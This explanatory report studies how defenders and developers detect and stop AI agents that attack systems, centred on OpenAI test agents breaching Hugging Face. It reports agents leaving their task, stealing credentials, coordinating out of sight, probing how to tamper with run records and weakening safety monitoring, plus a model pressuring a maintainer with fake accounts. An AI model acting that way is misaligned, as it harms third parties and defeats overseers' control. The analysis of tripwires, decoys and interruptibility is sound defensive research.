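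The defenders had even less time than that to prevent serious damage. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attacker went from its first foothold to full control of some production servers in 4 hours and 53 minutes.

Most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Ordinary defences therefore blocked the agents thousands of times without ending the attack, because the agents could quickly try another approach whenever one failed.

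The agents could also share what they learned. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the unauthorised message board, while InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 found a way to coordinate. The two figures may measure different things. Either way, blocking one agent would have left hundreds of others, some with the same stolen credentials.

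According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that separates real signals from routine noise in its security data. A combination of these signals exposed the attack. The company then closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

### Why the alerts did not bring a faster response

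Hugging Face's security software detected the agents before anyone stopped them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several layers of the company's defences produced signals. But the system did not raise the alerts' severity as it should have, and nobody connected them in time.

The weekend may have added to the delay. The agents were busiest on Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions by noze's count. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which points to Monday 13 July. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that they did not always do so before, although the company does not say that the weekend caused the delay.

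OpenAI had received warnings even earlier. By late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. Three alerts followed:

| Date | What OpenAI found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network and using a shared software service as a message board | Investigated, but let the test continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the same service, which had crashed | Took the service offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
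| 19 July | Unusual use of accounts connected to the service | Began stopping the tests 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert |

The tripwire worked, and the first alert led to an investigation that correctly traced the activity to the hacking test. The on-call staff then misjudged what the alert meant and advised that there was no need to stop the activity. OpenAI doesn't explain their reasoning, but scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, so it may have looked harmless.

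After the second alert, OpenAI briefly cut off the agents' access. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, agents were using it to reach the internet again. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about and then given agents the same kind of task in the same environment. Some of the new agents ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier message board was available, and they soon found another way to exchange messages.

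OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not recognise the message board's significance at the time. It also says a monitor it has since deployed, which reads models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and a page would have helped only if staff had decided to stop the test, which they did not do on 27 June.

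OpenAI noticed the agents in early July, when their heavy use overloaded the service and caused a crash. Hugging Face got no such warning. An employee who worked on its investigation told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, the agent used a setting that only simulates the result. This spared Hugging Face some damage, but it may also have made the intrusion harder to notice.

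### Did the defenders cut the agents off, or had the agents finished?

The evidence from Hugging Face suggests that the defenders ended the attack by OpenAI's models on 13 July, although in Forlini's timeline the models ended it, possibly because they had finished. According to noze, the last recorded action came after the security team had cut network access. The models had carried out 1,130 actions that day, including attempts to secure lasting access, which would have made little sense if they were about to leave. Hugging Face's summary, quoted by Schneier, also describes a "counter-intervention to stop the intrusion".

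But the agents had already obtained at least some of the data they were looking for. Hugging Face says they accessed five customer datasets which, judging by their names and contents, seem connected to the hacking exercises. OpenAI says a 731-megabyte private file for one of these exercises had reached its own test environment by 17:28 UTC on 12 July, almost 21 hours before the last action at Hugging Face. It also says the agents "successfully completed" their objectives.

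The defenders cut off the agents while they were still active, but too late to prevent the theft. The alert and response together took longer than the agents needed, so the timing condition for tripwires was not met. Cutting the agents off may still have prevented further harm, since they had stolen credentials for many of the company's internal systems and were collecting more.

The agents' activity fell from about 320 actions an hour on 11 July to 162 on 12 July and 79 on 13 July, counting only the hours up to the last action. This decline doesn't show how much work they had left. They might have been running out of things to do, or the defenders might have begun to obstruct them. Many agents with separate tasks took part, so some could have finished while others had not.

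Hugging Face's measures seem to have prevented a second intrusion. OpenAI was still running the same kind of test on 19 July, but neither company reports another intrusion into Hugging Face in those six days. However, agents that already had the files had less reason to go back.

In its investigation, Hugging Face first used commercial AI models to analyse the agents' commands, but the providers' safeguards blocked many of the requests because they resembled an attack. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. It describes the blocked requests as a problem for the forensic analysis and does not say that they delayed the response.

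### How OpenAI stopped its own agents

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems but couldn't shut them down. OpenAI could have shut them down at any time, but it didn't know that they had attacked anyone. After Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives 16 July.

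The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the agents concerned its own network. It came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after agents had regained internet access. By 14:43, agents had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets. By 15:59, they fully controlled one of the company's servers. At 17:34, one agent captured the flag that was the objective of its assigned exercise. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

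Some of these agents used a secret key that agents in an earlier run had left behind. OpenAI had not replaced the key because it had not yet discovered the earlier theft. Any interruption is likely to be temporary if the defender leaves the next agent a way back in.

The rest of the shutdown took days. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything running on the research model and closely related models, but on 29 July it found another copy still in use.

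OpenAI discovered the link to Hugging Face almost by accident. On 20 July, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. The two companies had been investigating the same incident for about a day without knowing it.

The account of how OpenAI stopped its agents comes mainly from OpenAI. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI had hired as an adviser, helped validate the key findings. Independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) excludes the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

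### Closing the attacker's account

Most attackers rent access to a model from a provider, which can close their account. The agent's next call to the model then fails, so the agent can't plan another step. Programs it has already installed on a victim's machine may keep running, but the agent can no longer direct them.

A provider can see the agent's instructions and reasoning, which the victim can't, and can interrupt attacks on many victims at once by closing one account.

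The best-known example is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 targets, according to *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* (ai-era.pages.dev). Anthropic said the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and, over the next ten days, mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the organisations affected.

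By then the group had already broken into a small number of its targets. Anthropic banned the accounts one by one, so the group could presumably keep using those not yet found. Ten days is more than twice as long as the whole recorded attack on Hugging Face. The bans may have spared the remaining targets, but Anthropic can't know how many the group would otherwise have breached.

SecurityBrief US reports that Google also disrupted several AI-assisted campaigns by disabling accounts and other resources connected to them. In another case, Google disabled resources linked to malware called PROMPTSPY, according to Digital Watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*.

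How much a closed account slows an attacker depends on how quickly the provider finds it and how quickly the attacker can replace it. If the provider takes T hours to close each account and the attacker needs s hours to switch to another, the attacker is without a model for this share of the time:

s / (T + s)

Suppose an attacker takes one hour to switch to a new account each time the provider closes one. The attacker loses about 0.4% of the time if the provider needs ten days to find each account, but about 86% if it needs only ten minutes. Closing accounts can therefore seriously disrupt a long campaign, but only if the provider finds them quickly.

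Acting fast also increases the risk of mistakes. Hugging Face's blocked requests show that a provider's automatic safeguards may not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. If the provider had closed Hugging Face's account instead of refusing individual requests, the victim would have lost a tool while responding to the attack.

### Stolen access and models without a provider

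Some attackers use AI models through someone else's account. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who entered a victim's cloud account, switched on its AI services and tried to get more computing power for them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers deliberately take over organisations' cloud systems this way. To the provider, the traffic appears to come from a paying customer with a normal history. Closing the account would stop the attacker but also cut off the customer, so it would be better to cancel only the stolen credentials, if the provider can identify them.

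An attacker may also use several providers, and could then continue with another if one closed the account. The ai-era.pages.dev wiki describes one person who used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government targets over about seven weeks. A human ran that campaign throughout, but an autonomous agent could switch models in the same way.

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model has no model account that a provider could close. If they run the model on rented computers, the company that owns the computers could close their rental account instead. An attacker with enough hardware of their own has neither account.

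Withdrawing the harness doesn't reliably stop attackers either. ARTEX's author withdrew the framework in October 2026, after criminals and spies had used it in real intrusions. But people who had downloaded it kept their copies, and Tracebit tested a modified version in November. ARTEX also works with models from several companies, so an operator who loses access to one can switch to another.

### Identifying the model behind an attack

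A victim that knows which model is attacking it can warn the model's provider. On 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know which model had attacked it. If Hugging Face had known and warned OpenAI on 13 July, OpenAI might have stopped its agents up to six days earlier.

*Say Shibboleth*, by Pasquini and colleagues, describes honeypots that could help with this by identifying an attacker's model from a list of candidates. They would probably have been less useful to Hugging Face, because the model behind most of that attack was an unreleased prototype and would not have been on any list. The method might have matched it to another OpenAI model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody has tested that.

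Even after the model has been correctly identified, its provider would have to find the attacker among possibly millions of users by comparing its records with the time and content of the victim's traffic. The two companies would have to cooperate, and they may have no existing contact. In the Hugging Face case, the companies were in contact by 17 July but didn't make the connection until 20 July. If the model is open-weight, there may be nobody to warn, though the victim could use knowledge of the model to choose a defence that works better against it.

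### A fully automated attack

On 16 November 2026, Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack run by AI without human involvement at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the system, which Google calls exploit_agent, watches for security updates to widely used software, works out which flaw each update fixes, and attacks systems that have not yet installed the update. Data on a server the attackers used pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

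Otto does not report any victim detecting the attack while it was in progress, or what ended it, if anything did. Cutting off the system's access to AI models would be hard because it combines commercial models with others that the attackers run themselves. A file in its code shows where to enter the keys for the commercial models. If a provider cancelled a key, the operator could enter a new one, and the attackers' own models would keep working in the meantime.

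Google also observed that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave plenty of evidence. This helps defenders, because an agent that leaves more evidence has more chances to set off an alarm. The ARTEX agent that produced 240 log events in one intrusion fits this pattern, as does the attack on Hugging Face, at least in the number of actions.

But a noisy attack can still be over before anyone responds. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, cites criminals who carried out a mass attack in six hours. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, he predicts that criminals will prefer "attacks that are faster than we can respond to". If he is right, the logs of these attacks will mostly help investigators afterwards.

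An attack can also produce many events without leaving clear evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face encrypted much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets they had stolen. Investigators recovered the rest after working out how to decode the data. Attackers may also not stay this fast. They have little reason to be quiet while speed works, but if automatic responses became common, they could tell their agents to slow down and make fewer attempts.

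### Why incident reports give a partial picture

Companies can report only the attacks they notice, and they choose which of those to make public. They rarely publicize one that a firewall stops in the first minute. Published incidents therefore tend to be attacks that went far enough to do damage before somebody caught them.

Published reports can show how a response went wrong, as the two companies' reports do, but not how often defenders respond in time. Suppose that agents carry out 100 attacks and victims publish reports on only ten, all of them attacks that were stopped late. Those reports would look the same whether defenders stopped 70 of the other attacks early and missed 20, or stopped ten early and missed 80.

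Some attacks become known only because someone other than the victim finds them. OpenAI's agents also broke into accounts on other services, and Forlini reports that OpenAI said it would notify the owners. According to ai-era.pages.dev, the Mexican campaign became public after a security company recovered the attacker's files. Model providers' reports are also biased, because providers see only attacks that use their models. The reports can't include an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately.

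It can also be hard to tell that an attacker is an AI agent. Hugging Face had unusually good evidence because it recovered some of the agents' logs from the system they had used to launch the attack. A victim with only its own logs might mistake an agent for a fast human with good scripts, and the incident would not be counted as an AI attack.

Honeypots on the open internet avoid some of these problems because they can record every visitor, whether or not an attack succeeds. Reworr and Volkov's honeypot identified about one potential AI agent for every million hacking attempts. Since then, AWS's honeypots have recorded an agent that worked with almost no human help. That one detailed case shows that such agents are active, but not how common they have become.

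Reworr and Volkov may also have missed some agents, and repeating the count with their method could miss even more. They recognised agents partly by their responses to planted instructions, so their method might miss an agent that ignores such instructions, as ARTEX did in NebuSec's test.

Public honeypots also mainly attract attackers that search the internet for any weak system. OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it held the answers to their test, and an agent with such a specific goal has little reason to visit an unrelated decoy.

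Companies could make incident reports more useful by publishing the same four timestamps for every attack they investigate, including those they stop early: when the agent first gained access, when the first alert came, when somebody acted on it, and when the agent last acted. OpenAI and Hugging Face have published most of these for one incident. With the same data for 50 attacks, researchers could begin to estimate how often defenders respond in time.

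## What do these results imply for stopping a misaligned agent?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were misaligned, meaning they pursued aims their developer had not intended. An outside defender can stop a misaligned agent in the same ways as an agent run by a criminal, because measures such as cancelling a password work on both. The agent's developer has far more power over it, but most of that power is useless until somebody notices a problem. Decoys might help developers notice, but nearly all the experiments so far used agents that were told to attack.

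### Interruptibility in alignment theory

Alignment researchers have long worried that an advanced agent might resist its developer's attempts to stop it. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, explains that an agent will by default take any option that makes a successful shutdown less likely if it understands that the shutdown would leave its goals less fulfilled. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) treats this problem as part of corrigibility, which means building an agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

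In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong formally defined interruptibility in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more important job of fetching boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it back in. The robot earns no reward on the interrupted trips, so it may learn to stay inside, although nobody wanted it to stop fetching boxes.

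The robot goes wrong because it treats the shutdowns as part of its task. Orseau and Armstrong therefore build the interruption into the agent. When the operator presses a button, the agent temporarily follows a different rule, such as standing still, as if it had chosen to do so. At each step:

chance of an action = θ × I × (its chance under the interruption rule) + (1 − θ × I) × (its chance under the agent's own policy)

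Here I is the probability that the agent should be interrupted, for instance because someone has pressed the button, and θ is the share of those interruptions that take effect. θ starts below 1 so that the agent can still explore the situations in which people interrupt it, and it rises towards 1 over time.

An agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions. One of the proofs uses an agent that can earn 0.9 per step by staying, or 1 per step by moving to a place where its operator may force it to take a worthless action. Rewards count half as much with each step of delay. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 in total and staying is worth 1.8. If at least half of the interruptions take effect, moving is worth less than 1.75. An agent that accounts for interruptions therefore stays, but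 a safely interruptible agent moves because it acts as though there will be none.

Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, values each action by assuming that the agent will act as well as possible afterwards, so a forced action doesn't distort its estimates. Sarsa learns from what the agent actually does next, including forced actions, so it needs a small change to become safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether other methods, such as policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly, could be fixed as easily. Developers mostly use methods of that kind to train language models, so the proofs don't cover today's attack agents.

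*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when an agent would choose to leave its off switch alone. In its model, a robot wants to benefit a human but isn't sure what the human wants. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of costing 10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

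0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

The robot should therefore wait as long as the human is wrong less than 40% of the time. A robot certain that the action was good would gain nothing by waiting, so it accepts the off switch because it is uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

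### Why neither result protects an outside defender

Both results concern an agent and the people it is supposed to serve. Orseau and Armstrong want the agent to be interruptible "just in the ways specified by the designers", for example by a digitally signed message. Hugging Face had no such message for OpenAI's agents. An outside defender who closes a session only changes the agent's environment, and the agent remains free to learn about that change and work around it. An agent could be safely interruptible by its developer and still become very good at avoiding a victim's defences, especially if it had trained against defenders who cut it off.

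The off-switch game has the same limit. An attack agent that isn't sure what its operator wants has a reason to let the operator stop it. But it learns little about the operator's wishes from the victim's efforts to stop it, so those efforts give it little reason to stop. A criminal's agent could halt whenever the criminal asked and still evade everyone else.

The theory is more useful to a developer whose own agent is misaligned, but its assumptions are least likely to hold in that case. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the agent's reward function is correct. If it is wrong, a safely interruptible agent may let its operator stop it, then return to the same behaviour when it resumes, because it has learned nothing from the interruption. The operator would have to fix the cause or keep interrupting the agent. In the off-switch game, an agent that is confident in the wrong aim has no reason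 to let a human decide whether to switch it off.

### What a defender and a developer can each do

An outside defender sees only the requests that reach its own systems. If it shuts the agent out, the agent keeps running elsewhere and can move on to another victim. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also got into a user's account at another service and the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. Hugging Face could not have protected either victim by defending its own network.

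The developer controls the computers, the credentials and the model, so it can end every run at once. It can also read at least some of the agent's reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which one advanced model reviews another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's pre-release tests of new models suggest that several of the properties this review depends on are weakening.

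But the developer has to notice that something is wrong. Hugging Face detected the agents and cut them off six days before OpenAI began to stop them, even though OpenAI's first alert came two weeks before the break-in. Hugging Face may have had the easier judgement to make, since it had no reason to expect this activity on its servers, whereas OpenAI's agents were supposed to be hacking.

Only OpenAI could have read the agents' reasoning at the time of the attack. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks, but joined it anyway. METR also describes agents looking into how to tamper with the records of their own runs, so a developer can't rely on those records alone. The victim's logs are a useful check because they are stored on systems separate from the developer's monitoring, though an intruder may tamper with them too.

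Some of a developer's controls work even if nobody notices an attack. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, the day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. If those runs ended because they reached a preset limit, that limit helped stop the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI found the worst behaviour when agents had plenty of time and tokens for a task that might be impossible. The agents were also running without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its public models. A developer could check that tasks are solvable, shorten the runs and keep more safeguards on.

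This finding is less comforting for outside defenders. Blocking an agent makes its task harder, perhaps impossible, and a persistent agent may then start looking for a route that nobody intended. The experiments on blocking and revocation could not have shown this because they mostly gave agents one target and a short time limit.

Sometimes the organisation running an agent isn't its developer. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI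 says no real-world harm resulted.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests in response. Before resuming, it tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI could take these steps without changing the model, whereas the maintainer of the software project could only refuse the code.

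### Would decoys reveal a misaligned agent?

A developer could plant fake credentials and files in the network where its own agents work. An agent that used one would probably have gone beyond its task. The developer could then suspend the agent without first interpreting its reasoning or proving what its goal was.

A decoy could also produce an alert that is harder to explain away than the network scanning OpenAI let continue in June, because using a password that belongs to no exercise doesn't look like normal work.

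The experiments give this idea some support. Nearly all the successful agents in Tracebit's June tests touched a canary before doing anything critical, so agents that hunt for credentials do tend to find the fake ones. In a real case, the cheating model set off a security alert at AISI. AISI says the model had written and run code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. AISI does not describe a decoy, but the alert exposed a model that was overstepping its task without anyone knowing the model's motives.

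Tracebit's agents, however, were openly attacking. A misaligned agent might spend nearly all its time on legitimate work and take a single forbidden shortcut. If the shortcut was already in view, like the leaked key in Ghifiardi's test, the agent might never come across a decoy.

An agent can also do harm using only the access it already has. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents doing routine coding work had weakened OpenAI's safety monitoring. OpenAI, which disclosed this in October 2026, said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. A fake password would probably not have caught this, because the agents had no need to steal access. A developer would need a different kind of tripwire, such as an alarm that goes off whenever monitoring stops or changes.

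False alarms would be a problem too, since legitimate agents sometimes read or use bait. A developer can handle these alarms better than an outside defender can, because it can read the agent's instructions and reasoning and pause one run without locking out a customer.

Developers would also have to be careful about training models on decoy alerts. If a developer penalised a model every time it touched a decoy, the model might learn to leave other people's credentials alone, or it might learn to recognise decoys and avoid only those. The second outcome would resemble the warehouse robot's mistake, because the model would have learned to avoid being interrupted rather than to leave the credentials alone. Keeping decoy alerts out of the training data would reduce this risk, but the developer would then need another way to correct the behaviour.

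### When the model suspects a test

A decoy in a developer's network is a kind of secret test, and models increasingly watch for tests. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). If a misaligned model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, it might leave every decoy alone.

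In 96% of runs, the model considered the possibility that it was in a test, which is weaker than believing it. The suspicion was correct, but to judge how useful it would be to the model, we would need to know how often the model has the same thought during ordinary work. If that rate were also 96%, the suspicion would not help the model tell the two settings apart.

A better measure would show how often suspicion changes what a model does. Anthropic tried to measure this using tools that examine the model's internal workings, as cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behaviour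 changed, or in which direction.

The direction matters because suspicion can make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

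Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The same advice seems right for decoys. An agent that uses a fake password because it guesses it is in a test might one day make the same guess when the password is real.

Suspicion may instead make an agent leave the decoys alone. If the agent can't tell decoys from real credentials, it has to leave both alone to be safe, so the developer gets no alert but the agent steals nothing. The serious danger is an agent that can tell them apart and, despite the recognition–action gap, avoids the decoys because being caught would have consequences.

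If suspicion makes a model avoid decoys, an alert is still worth investigating, but the absence of alerts becomes weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model would steal credentials, and that a model that would steal them has a 90% chance of touching a decoy within a month. If a well-behaved model never touched one, a month without an alert would lower the developer's estimate from 10% to about 1%. If suspicion cut the thieving model's chance of touching a decoy to 10%, the same month without an alert would lower the estimate only to about 9%.

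More realistic tests might reduce the problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can tell evaluation from deployment in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, and AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment settings. Decoys in a working network have an advantage because everything around them is real, so only the decoy itself can reveal the test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges as a limitation that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Its headings on internal use of the company's models cover automated monitoring after the fact, isolated environments, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block actions. None mentions decoys, though "other forms of asynchronous monitoring" could include them. A laboratory that used decoys would have good reason to keep the details private, since a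 published description could end up in the training data of the models it wanted to catch.

Outside researchers could test the idea without access to a laboratory's own network. They could give agents ordinary office and coding work, including some tasks that are secretly impossible, and place fake credentials nearby without telling any agent to attack. They would record every time an agent overstepped its task and count how many of those agents touched a decoy first. Comparing results from the solvable and impossible tasks would show whether the decoys mostly catch agents under pressure to cheat or harmlessly curious ones.
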